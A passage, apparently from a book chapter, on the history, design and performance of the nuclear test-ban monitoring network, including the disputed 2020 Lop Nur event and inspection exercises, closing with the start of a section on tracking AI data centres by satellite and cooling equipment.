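By the early 1970s several governments had good seismic stations but no regular way of pooling their records. In July 1973 seismologists met at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where governments discussed arms control. According to Console, in *The GSE Story*, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left convinced that one-off meetings would achieve nothing concrete and that the conference needed a permanent group of experts with a clear mandate from governments.

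Sweden proposed such a group, and on 22 July 1976 the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts. The conference did not begin negotiating a comprehensive test ban until 1994, so for most of its twenty years the group designed a system that no treaty required.

### Twenty years of rehearsal

The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed linking more than fifty existing earthquake observatories. According to Ringdal and colleagues, one of whom was the group's scientific secretary throughout, the plan had two levels of data. Each observatory would routinely send a few numbers for every signal, such as its arrival time, main frequency and size. It would send the waveform, the recording itself, only on request. Waveforms are many orders of magnitude larger, and the group planned to use the telecommunication system that the world's weather services already shared.

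The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move in small steps, and for many years Soviet experts attended no technical workshops outside Geneva. This changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador suggested that the system make much more use of digital waveforms, and the group, which had already run the first of three worldwide tests, redesigned it accordingly.

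| | 1984 test | 1991 test | 1995 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December | 22 April to 9 June | January 1995 to March 2000 |
| Stations | 75 in 37 countries | 60 in 34 countries | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary at the end, with 60 countries taking part |
| Data exchanged | Basic readings | Readings and pieces of waveform | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request |
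| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | The same three and Canberra | Arlington |

The 1984 test showed that the stations needed better equipment and common standards. In 1991 each of the four centres worked out its own list of events, and they took turns merging the four lists into one. The group concluded that a real system should have a single centre.

The 1991 software was also too weak. Stations are always recording signals from many events, and a computer has to work out which signals belong together. The usual method was to guess a location, look for signals that would fit it and try different combinations. In 1989 NORSAR had developed an alternative called generalized beamforming. The computer covers the Earth with a grid, which in the worldwide version had 2,562 points, or one for every 200,000 square kilometres. For each point and each moment, it calculates when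 a wave from there would reach every station and adds up the stations that recorded a signal at the right time. If the total is high enough, it declares an event at that point. This applies the delay-and-add method of a seismic array to a worldwide network.

An extended version of this software ran the third test, a full rehearsal. The data centre in Arlington had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year, which the United States paid. From January 1995 it issued a daily list of events while diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating.

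The negotiators had seen the plan for the third test in March 1994 and adopted much of it. The treaty provides for one data centre and two tiers of seismic stations, and most of the stations on its primary list had taken part in the test. The Arlington centre kept running until March 2000, when the United States gave its software to the new organisation in Vienna. The negotiators could therefore study a working system, while the experts of 1958 had seven weeks and data from one underground explosion. But participation in the test was voluntary, and it depended on one government being willing to pay for the most expensive part.

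### Four kinds of station

The Group of Scientific Experts had dealt only with seismology. Late in 1994 the negotiators formed another group, under the British scientist Peter Marshall, to consider every technique. Few countries had shared what they knew about techniques other than seismology, so the members first had to agree on what each could achieve. They considered a dedicated satellite system but found the price frightening. They also left out detectors for a bomb's light and radio pulse. Governments that have such instruments, as the United States has had since Vela, can still use them to reach their own conclusions.

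The IMS is to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. In the table, "certified" means that a station has met the CTBTO's technical standards, and "data received" is the average share of expected data that certified stations delivered. The numbers come from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

| Network | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data received, 2024 | Purpose |
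|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 88 percent | Detect and locate explosions underground |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84 percent | Improve the locations |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 85 percent | Detect explosions in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 98 percent | Detect explosions in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 96 percent for particles, 87 percent for gases | Show that an explosion was nuclear |
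| Laboratories | 16 | 14 | not applicable | Analyse samples from radionuclide stations again |

Eleven stations are enough for the oceans because sound travels so far in water. Lawrence recounts in *The CTBTO Hydroacoustic Network at 25 years* that the negotiators chose a network that could locate explosions as well as help to tell them from other events. Six stations use hydrophones in the sea. The other five use seismometers on islands with steep shores, where sound from the ocean turns into seismic waves as it hits the land. At the hydrophone stations, three instruments form a triangle with sides of about two kilometres. Sound crosses that distance in a little over a second, and the differences in arrival time show which direction it came from.

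Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations can show where an explosion happened and roughly how large it was. A large chemical explosion produces much the same waves as a nuclear one, so proof that an explosion was nuclear has to come from the radionuclide stations.

Filters can catch the particles from a test in the air, but an underground test leaks mostly gas, especially xenon. The treaty therefore provides for noble gas detectors at 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations. By the end of 2025 the organisation had installed 32 and certified 26, which makes this the least complete part of the network, although it is the most useful against a hidden underground test.

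Xenon on its own is also weak evidence. Plants that make medical isotopes release the same gas, and the amount in the air varies greatly from place to place and day to day. Since 2008 the European Union has funded measurements of this background, and the organisation now runs three transportable detectors in Japan for the same purpose. Analysts also use weather data to calculate where a sample of air has been. The strongest evidence of a test is a seismic event, which gives a place and time, together with xenon in air that passed over that place soon afterwards.

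### From the station to Vienna

The fastest seismic waves from an underground nuclear explosion reach stations between 3,000 and 10,000 kilometres away after roughly 6 to 13 minutes. Primary stations send their recordings continuously, by satellite, cable or mobile network, to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where they arrive almost at once. In 2025 the communications network carried about 36 gigabytes a day and was available 96.6 percent of the time. It missed its target of 99.5 percent mostly because of long power cuts and building work at some sites.

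Computers produce the first list of events about an hour after an event, according to the CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. A conference poster, *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, gives the delay as an hour and a half. The list uses only primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. It leaves out infrasound, which travels at about 300 metres a second and takes almost three hours to cover 3,000 kilometres.

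The computers then retrieve selected auxiliary stations' recordings from around the time of each event to locate it more precisely. The second list, with auxiliary and infrasound data, is ready by four in the morning, and the third, with late arrivals, by six.

Analysts then go through the third list. They correct arrival times, relabel waves that the software misidentified and add signals that it missed. In another pass, analysts look for events that the computers failed to find, and others check the quality of the result. The centre has issued the final list, called the Reviewed Event Bulletin, daily since February 2000, according to Wang, Rambolamanana and colleagues (2023). It takes longer than the automatic lists because people have to examine the events. When analysts worked only business hours, as in 2012, they might not examine a late Friday event until Monday.

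The centre is changing the software at the start of this process. In 2025 the member states' technical working group agreed that analysts should start from the output of a program called NET-VISA. The program uses Bayesian statistics to look for the set of events that best explains all the signals, given what analysts already know about where events usually happen and how well each station detects them. Analysts will still check its results.

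The data centre also offers a version of the bulletin that leaves out events that look natural. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* describes a trial of this at the Arlington centre. The centre screened out events that were too deep, lay offshore or had surface waves too strong for an explosion. It also compared each event's high-frequency waves with those of past events in the same region. The trial covered more than 30,000 events above magnitude 3.5 from 1996 and 1997, including two Chinese nuclear tests. Many small earthquakes give too little data for any of these checks, so an event that stays on the list is not necessarily suspicious.

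### Why three stations

A seismic event enters the reviewed bulletin only if at least three primary stations recorded signals that help to fix its location. It also needs a score above 4.6, which depends on the number and type of measurements.

Suppose that five primary stations are well placed to record a small explosion, and that each has a 0.7 chance of detecting it. There are ten ways to choose three stations out of five and five ways to choose four, so the chance that at least three detect it is

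10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

This is below the 90 percent that the National Research Council requires for reliable detection. Each station would need a detection probability of about 0.75 to reach that level.

The rule exists because stations also record noise. Suppose each of the five stations has a 5 percent chance of recording a stray signal just when a wave from a given place would arrive. The table compares the three-station rule with others.

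| Stations that must agree | Chance of detecting the real explosion | Chance that noise looks like an event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 percent | 23 percent |
| 2 | 97 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 3 | 84 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 4 | 53 percent | 0.003 percent |

A false alarm rate of 2.3 percent at each grid point is too high for a computer that checks thousands of points around the clock. Requiring four stations would remove almost all the remaining false alarms, but the network would miss nearly half of the explosions of this size.

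If one of the five stations is out of order, the chance that at least three of the other four detect the explosion drops to 65 percent. If each of the five works 88 percent of the time, as the primary network's stations did on average in 2024, the chance that at least three detect it is about 71 percent.

These calculations assume that stations succeed or fail independently, which is not quite true. A large earthquake can drown out a small explosion at many stations at once, and a tester might try to exploit this. Seismologists can sometimes detect the explosion anyway. In September 1979, waves from a Soviet test of less than a kiloton reached Norway about a minute after those from a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Kamchatka. The explosion was hard to see in the usual frequency band but clear at higher frequencies, where the earthquake's waves were weaker.

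The three-station rule also has critics. The abstract *Role of 'Event Definition Criteria' in Compromising the Improvement of CTBTO Seismic* (2013) traces the rule to the Arlington centre in the mid-1990s, where its main purpose was to limit the analysts' workload. The Vienna centre took over the rule, and according to the abstract, nobody had reviewed it in more than fifteen years.

It was already clear in 1995 that such a rule would leave out events that analysts believed were real. Mykkeltveit et al. (1995) listed 207 such events that analysts had found with the NORSAR array alone, and another bulletin confirmed only 11 of them. However, a single array could misplace an event by several hundred kilometres, which is a good reason to want more stations.

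As the network grew, analysts found more events that did not meet the formal criteria. They keep these in the Late Event Bulletin, which according to Kværna et al. (2011) contains everything in the reviewed bulletin plus real events that fail the criteria. For example, an event recorded by two primary stations and one auxiliary station can go into the late bulletin but not the reviewed one. *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products* (2025), another conference poster, counts 24,114 events in the late bulletin in 2002, of which about 4.5 percent failed the criteria. In 2024 there were 47,553, of which 34,849 met the criteria. The reviewed bulletin therefore left out about 12,700 events, more than a quarter of the late bulletin's total.

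Nearly all of the omitted events are presumably natural or industrial, so leaving them out matters little for earthquake statistics. It matters more for a test ban, because a very small explosion near two sensitive stations is the kind of event the rule would exclude. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, also cites the rules and the wide spacing of the stations to explain why the reviewed bulletin has fewer events than the bulletins of other global networks.

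Seismologists can also monitor a particular place by calculating the largest event that could have happened there without producing more ground motion than the stations recorded. This method, called threshold monitoring, needs no minimum number of detections. With it, NORSAR can say on most days that nothing above magnitude 2.5 has happened near Novaya Zemlya. Ringdal and colleagues tried it on records from three Nordic arrays for 24 October 1990, the day of the last Soviet test. The results from each array had several peaks, many of them from local disturbances. When they combined the three, the test stood out and few other peaks remained, including two from earthquakes in China. They estimated that the method could lower the threshold at Novaya Zemlya by about one magnitude unit compared with standard processing. The Vienna centre now runs a version with software from NORSAR.

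### Who decides whether it was a test

The secretariat in Vienna collects, processes and distributes the data, but leaves member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, the secretariat itself assesses whether states are keeping their commitments.

Delegations made clear early in the negotiations that they wanted governments to make the final assessment. Governments can also use data from their own satellites and intelligence services. Every member state is entitled to the raw data as well as the bulletins, so any of them can repeat the analysis. This access removes one cause of the 1959 quarrels over seismic data, but governments can still interpret the same records differently.

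The arrangement favours countries that have seismologists. Norway's parliament decided in 1999 that the country should act as if the treaty were already in force. It made NORSAR the national data centre, which analyses the Vienna data for the government. NORSAR now has staff on duty around the clock, and after foreign nuclear tests it has given ministers details that the secretariat has no mandate to provide.

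Many states have nothing comparable, and since 2022 the secretariat has run a programme to change this. Seventeen states have set up or revived a national data centre, and 19 have received equipment. The secretariat also gives the centres free software and training, and the treaty allows a state to ask it for a more detailed technical analysis of an event. Without this help, a state with no analysts might have to rely on a larger ally, which may have its own reasons for accusing or excusing someone.

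If states remain suspicious after looking at the data, the treaty provides for an on-site inspection, but only once it is in force.

### The system in late 2026

The treaty can enter into force only after 44 listed countries ratify it. Many delegations had expected it to require only a set number of ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with 65. But during the test-ban talks, that convention was nearing 65 ratifications without either of the two largest owners of chemical weapons. Most delegations then wanted the test-ban treaty to include all the nuclear powers and the countries close to having a bomb from the start, but preferred not to name them. They settled on requiring ratification by the members of the negotiating conference that had nuclear reactors. This was tactful, but it allows any of the 44 to keep the treaty from entering into force.

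Tonga ratified in the summer of 2026, bringing the number of ratifications to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

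A Preparatory Commission of the states that have signed, now 187, has therefore run the system provisionally since November 1996. Its secretariat had 340 staff in July 2025, not counting the people who look after the stations for their host countries.

The host countries own and operate the stations under rules set by the organisation. Facility agreements between the hosts and the Commission cover matters such as access, security and customs. According to the CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*, 42 of the 89 host countries had agreements in force in 2026, and another nine had signed agreements that were not yet in force. The countries that have not signed include the United States, China, Japan and Germany. Stations can operate without an agreement, but the lack of one can slow the work, since an agreement exempts spare parts from tax and speeds them through customs. In 2025 the secretariat sent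 350 shipments to 63 host countries.

The Commission's budget for 2025 was $139.3 million. Its resources from 1997 to 2025 came to about $3.1 billion. Only 18 percent of that, $558 million, was for installing and upgrading stations, and much of the rest has gone on running the system. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* asks how long states will keep paying for a system whose treaty is not in force. They have paid for almost thirty years, but the budget they approved for 2026 and 2027 has no nominal growth, so inflation will reduce what it buys.

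The equipment is getting old. The secretariat has put off replacing much of it and says it cannot keep doing so. In 2025 it worked on 62 replacement or renovation projects at certified stations and finished 13. It also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were about to. Host countries must pay for the upkeep of auxiliary seismic stations, which some developing countries cannot manage without help. Two such stations in Indonesia started working again in 2025.

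The longest repair was to a hydroacoustic station off Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean. It has two sets of hydrophones, and in March 2014 the cable to the northern set broke 189 kilometres from shore. That set had been out of service for three years when the organisation certified the last of its eleven hydroacoustic stations in June 2017 and announced that this part of the network was complete (CTBTO, 2017). Certification shows that a station met the standard when it was assessed, so a certified station may not be working now.

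In 2026, according to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*, a cable ship lowered a grapnel almost two kilometres to the seabed, brought up one end of the cable and connected it to test equipment on board. The hydrophones still worked after twelve years without power. The crew spliced in a new length of cable, and on 17 June data reached Vienna for the first time since 2014. The United States and Britain provided most of the support, with contributions from Denmark, Finland, Israel and Slovakia.

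## What the International Monitoring System has detected, and the disputed event of June 2020

North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion in this century. It set off six between October 2006 and September 2017, in tunnels under Mount Mantap at its Punggye-ri test site, and the IMS detected all of them. The table gives magnitudes from the Vienna data centre and yields calculated with the formula for the old Soviet site in Kazakhstan, m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield.

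| Date | Magnitude | Yield by the formula | Radioactive gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 kt | Xenon in Canada, about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1 kt | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 kt | Xenon in Japan, 55 days later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 kt | Nothing conclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kt | None |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 kt | South Korea reported traces |

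Twenty-two seismic stations recorded North Korea's first nuclear test, 61 the second and 94 the third, as the explosions got larger and the network grew. After the third test, in 2013, member states had the first automatic estimate in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test.

These yields are rough. Published estimates for most of the smaller tests are two or three times higher, partly because North Korea buried its devices deeper than usual, which weakens the signal. The magnitude of the 2017 test is also uncertain. Yeni Şafak's *North Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* gives 6.3, with a yield of 100 to 250 kilotons. Using 6.3 instead of 6.1 in the formula raises the yield from about 160 to 290 kilotons.

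The same article reports a study in *Science* that counted 1,399 small earthquakes around Mount Mantap between 2008 and 2025. They became more frequent about three weeks after the 2017 test, when aftershocks would normally be dying away, because the explosions had damaged the crust and reactivated old faults. Future tremors there will therefore be harder to interpret than those from the first six tests.

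### Why some tests leave no gas

An underground nuclear explosion melts the rock around it and compresses the rock beyond that, which can seal the cavity. Xenon can escape only through cracks or a badly plugged tunnel, and the North Korean tunnels had several hundred metres of rock above them. Wind then has to carry the gas to a detector before it decays. Half of the xenon-133 decays in a little over five days, so about a sixth is left after two weeks and about one part in 1,400 after 55 days.

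The 2013 detection was possible because gas leaked out many weeks after the test, perhaps when someone opened a tunnel. The detector in Japan also picked up a second form of xenon, xenon-131m, which decays less than half as fast as the first. The ratio of the two indicates how long ago they formed, as the isotopes on the filter papers did in 1949, and it agreed with the date of the test.

Without radioactive gas, the network cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear. This evidence matters most for small explosions, which also produce less gas. The seismic signal from North Korea's 2006 test could have come from a few hundred tons of chemical explosive, less than the Soviet Union detonated in Kirgizia in 1960, so the xenon was important evidence. Nobody needed xenon to identify the 2017 test as nuclear, because nobody could have put 100,000 tons of TNT inside a mountain unnoticed.

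### The accusation and the denial

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a "yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (Michigan Public, 2026) and hiding its tests by decoupling, which means setting them off in large cavities. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls DiNanno's statement the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably" carried out tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018.

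Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the evidence on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich time, about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion", according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He would not estimate its size. He also declined to tell a reporter whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings, according to Connecticut Public's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

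A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. The claim about a pretext had some basis, since President Trump had said on 30 October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others. China has offered no other explanation of the signal. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, argues that this silence makes the accusation more credible, but the silence is weak evidence because China is secretive about its nuclear weapons in any case.

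### Two statements from Vienna

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded to DiNanno's speech the same day. He said that nothing the IMS picked up on 22 June 2020 looked like a nuclear test, and that a closer analysis had not changed this. On 17 February, the day Yeaw spoke, the CTBTO (2026) issued a second statement, reporting that the IMS had detected "two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 on 22 June 2020. Both were far below the 500 tonnes at which the network can identify a test, so its data alone could not establish their cause.

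The statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the first is about events that look like a nuclear test and the second is about events too small to classify. But anyone who read only the first would have concluded that the network had recorded nothing. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the CTBTO waited eleven days to mention the two events, and suspects that the organisation had been in contact with the US government. The network's rules may explain part of the confusion, because an event enters the data centre's reviewed bulletin only if three primary stations help to locate it, and by Osugi's account only the station in Kazakhstan recorded these two.

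### What one station can show

NORSAR found the signal independently. According to Liang, it reported strong compressional waves and weak shear waves, a pattern that can point to an explosion, but said an earthquake can look the same when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. An earthquake sends out stronger compressional waves in some directions than in others, and a single station may lie in one of the strong directions. With several stations around the event, seismologists can check whether the pattern is the same on every side. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

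A larger event nearby, a magnitude 4.8 earthquake close to the test site on 27 February 2022, was much easier to identify because there was more data. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared its waves, recorded across central Asia, with those of past events and found them more like those of earlier earthquakes in the area than those of Chinese tests.

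SWP interprets the 2020 record more confidently. It treats the two signals as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity, which would fit both decoupling and Yeaw's "singular" explosion. It also places the event beneath the test site and says that national stations recorded it too. The published positions do not support this interpretation well. A cavity collapses where the explosion was, but the two points in the CTBTO's statement are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. However, positions that depend on one station could easily be wrong by that much, so they do not rule out a collapse.

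SWP also argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This argument is circular, because SWP reaches that yield by assuming that the explosion was decoupled. The State Department's estimate from the seismic record is 10 tons, which does not require a nuclear device.

### Checking the size

The table puts a magnitude of 2.75 directly into the magnitude-yield formula, with constants from other sites because none for Lop Nur are available here. The slope is 0.75 for larger tests and 1 for very small ones. The last two columns multiply the result by decoupling factors of 20 to 40 for hard rock and 70 for salt, which Liang takes from the National Research Council's 2012 study.

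| Formula | Without a cavity | Decoupled in hard rock | Decoupled in salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, slope 0.75 | 5 tons | 110–220 tons | 380 tons |
| Kazakhstan, slope 1 | 20 tons | 400–800 tons | 1,400 tons |
| Novaya Zemlya, slope 1 | 28 tons | 560–1,130 tons | 2,000 tons |

For example, the second row gives 10^(2.75 – 4.45) = 10^(–1.7) kilotons, or 20 tons. These figures are consistent with the published estimates. Osugi reports that NORSAR calculated 3 to 15 tons. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told American public radio that the signal would correspond to perhaps tens of tons, or to hundreds of tons and even a kiloton if the explosion was in a large cavity.

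The formula thus allows any yield from 5 to 2,000 tons, and it cannot narrow that range because it was not meant for such small events. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) notes that ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. The smallest shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as the 2020 event. Changing the slope from 0.75 to 1 makes little difference near one kiloton but quadruples the yield at magnitude 2.75. The magnitude comes from one station, and an error of 0.3 would change the yield by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

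The decoupling factor depends on geology that outsiders disagree about. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang points out that China held its past tests there in granite and other rock, in which case the lower factors would apply. There is no published record of a decoupled test in hard rock, so even 20 to 40 is an estimate.

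These numbers can't be used to tell whether the event was an explosion, because the formula also gives a yield for an earthquake.

### Searching the records and the pictures

The data centre's list of events in the region is far from complete. It contains more than 5,000 events from 2003 to 2025 but becomes unreliable below about magnitude 4, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026). Kitov helped develop a more sensitive search method for IMS data and applied it to three days around the alleged test.

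The method is called waveform cross-correlation. A computer takes the recording of a known event as a template, slides it along the continuous record from the same station and measures how well the shapes match at each point. A close match reveals a weak signal that ordinary detectors miss because they look only for a rise in energy. Kitov estimates that the method can detect signals about ten times smaller. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing*, used it to search records from a station in north-eastern China for small North Korean tests that another researcher had inferred from radioactive traces in 2010.

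The search covered about 580,000 square kilometres and used 76 templates. It produced 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, and no analyst has reviewed them. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00, compared with about 11 if they had been spread evenly through the day. Kitov takes this as a hint that most were blasts in open-pit mines and other industrial work. If his times are in Greenwich time, the 9:18 signal also falls within those hours, but he does not link any of the 30 events to it.

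He found no sign of a hidden test, but his method was poorly suited to finding one. A template works only for events within a few kilometres of the one it was made from, or a few tens of kilometres for distant stations. His templates came from the data centre's reviewed bulletin, which starts in 2000. China's last acknowledged test was in 1996, so none of the templates can come from an acknowledged Chinese test. Liang cites a 2020 report by two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who thought templates from known test sites might let the IMS detect new explosions there of a few tons or less. A government with good recordings of the old Lop Nur tests could try this.

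His count also shows how common such tremors are. If thirty events in three days were spread evenly, a circle 60 kilometres in radius would see one about every five days. Most of them cluster elsewhere, but even at a tenth of that rate there would be about seven a year near any given point. The significance of this tremor therefore depends on how the United States arrived at 22 June 2020. A tremor at the right place would be striking if other intelligence had already pointed to that day. But if analysts searched years of records for something that looked like an explosion, they were likely to find an event like this one eventually. Yeaw has refused to discuss other intelligence, so it is unclear which happened.

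Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but they add that China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or in that tunnel without leaving visible marks. Kitov gives a radius of roughly 20 metres for a cavity that would decouple a one-kiloton explosion. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, so 400 tons would need a radius of about 15 metres. Miners would have to remove some 13,000 cubic metres of rock, which they could have done long before March.

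Rodgers and Bermudez also checked public earthquake catalogues. The only candidate was a magnitude 4.1 tremor at 18:38 local time, about 200 kilometres from the site. It is evidently the event that the data centre's bulletin lists at 10:38 Greenwich time with magnitude 3.87, and Kitov considers it too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test.

American intelligence agencies believe China has held a series of very small tests at Lop Nur, according to a *Washington Post* report of 9 March relayed by UNITED24 Media. On 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment*, American scientists set off chemical explosives with tracer chemicals in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of decoupled explosions. Such experiments could reduce the uncertainty about the decoupling factor, but they cannot show what happened in 2020.

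### What 500 tonnes means

The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but the IMS was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton. Floyd told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* in November 2026 that the threshold is now half that, 500 tonnes anywhere in the world. He said the network will become more sensitive but will never register explosions with yields close to zero, because it was not designed to (Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*).

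The 500-ton figure is a worst-case limit, close to the 560 tons that the network's 2007 threshold implied for rock that carries seismic waves poorly. In well-covered regions the network would detect many smaller explosions. But the figure is too optimistic if the tester uses a cavity to muffle the explosion. With a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons in a cavity would send out the same signal as an ordinary one of 500 tons. Scaling up from Kitov's figure, the cavity would need a radius of 43 to 54 metres, and nobody is known to have built one that large for this purpose.

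Below the threshold, Osugi writes, the treaty relies on consultation between the states concerned, voluntary confidence-building measures and on-site inspection. None of these is available before the treaty enters into force. One of the confidence-building measures is notice of chemical explosions larger than 300 tonnes, which Osugi suggests could prevent suspicions like those of 2026. It would hardly have helped here, because an ordinary chemical blast that produced this signal would have been only 3 to 15 tons.

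Governments could do some of this without the treaty. Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese test sites. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to Nevada, but SWP reports that China and Russia declined.

### Inspection, and the exercise in Namibia

Once the treaty is in force, a member state that suspects a test can request an inspection of the area. If the CTBTO's Executive Council, a body of member states, approves the request, an international team goes to the site. "The final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground," Floyd said when the CTBTO (2025) announced its latest inspection rehearsal. No inspections can take place until the nine remaining required states ratify the treaty.

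An inspection of the 2020 event would have been difficult even so. The treaty limits the inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres. A circle of that size is 36 kilometres across, too small to include both positions the CTBTO published. Inspectors would also have had to arrive quickly, because they look for xenon and for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock and has a half-life of about 35 days. By February 2026, more than 2,000 days after the event, neither gas would have been left to find.

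Because no real inspection can take place, the CTBTO stages mock ones. The third large exercise, after those in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, was scheduled for 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia, according to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation (2026). Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that in early November some 250 experts were searching the desert for evidence of a simulated nuclear test.

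Under the plan Summers and Bramnik describe in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, participants enter Namibia at the port of Walvis Bay and work from a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund, with support from Vienna. The inspection area is close to the maximum size the treaty allows. The organisers expected to ship about 150 tonnes of equipment. A group of outside experts wrote the scenario and placed evidence in the field without using any nuclear material. One team plays the inspectors and another the inspected state, while others act for the governments that asked for the inspection. Floyd told *Kommersant* that the participants came from more than 60 countries, including Russia.

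The treaty allows inspectors 17 kinds of activity, from flying over the area with cameras to drilling. The table shows how some of the most important ones have developed.

| Technique | 2008 | 2014 | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening for aftershocks | 30 stations | 50 stations | Available, with data sent by radio or network |
| Measuring xenon | Not used | Used, with equipment from member states | Fully available |
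| Measuring argon-37 | Demonstration only | Used, with equipment from member states | Laboratory analysis away from the site; field equipment in development |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Limited use | Full use | Fully available |
| Drilling | Not used | Not used | Concept only |

After the exercise in Jordan, where inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques, Floyd's predecessor Lassina Zerbo declared it "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion from the organisation, as quoted in Global Issues' *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). The 2020 event shows that this was too confident, because inspectors have to know where to look. Jordan had also agreed to host the exercise, so it had no reason to obstruct them. The inspectors did no drilling there, which is a serious gap. If the gas has decayed or never escaped, the most direct proof of an underground nuclear explosion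 is a sample of the melted rock around it, which inspectors can get only by drilling.

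## Watching AI development from outside: data centres, chips and electricity

The IMS can detect a large nuclear test without the tester's cooperation because the explosion shakes the ground. Training a frontier AI model gives off no such signal. A developer runs data through thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the product is a file. No outside instrument records when that file becomes better at some task than any before it. But the chips need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, only a few companies design them, and a large site generates permits and financial filings. The nearest nuclear parallel is AFOAT-1's krypton-85 measurements, which were a guide to Soviet plutonium production but not to the bombs.

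### Buildings and cooling equipment

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers learn of sites from the news, company announcements or social media, then look for them in satellite images. After press reports placed Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

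Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units matter most, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch fitted a formula to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that researchers can estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. Then

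IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

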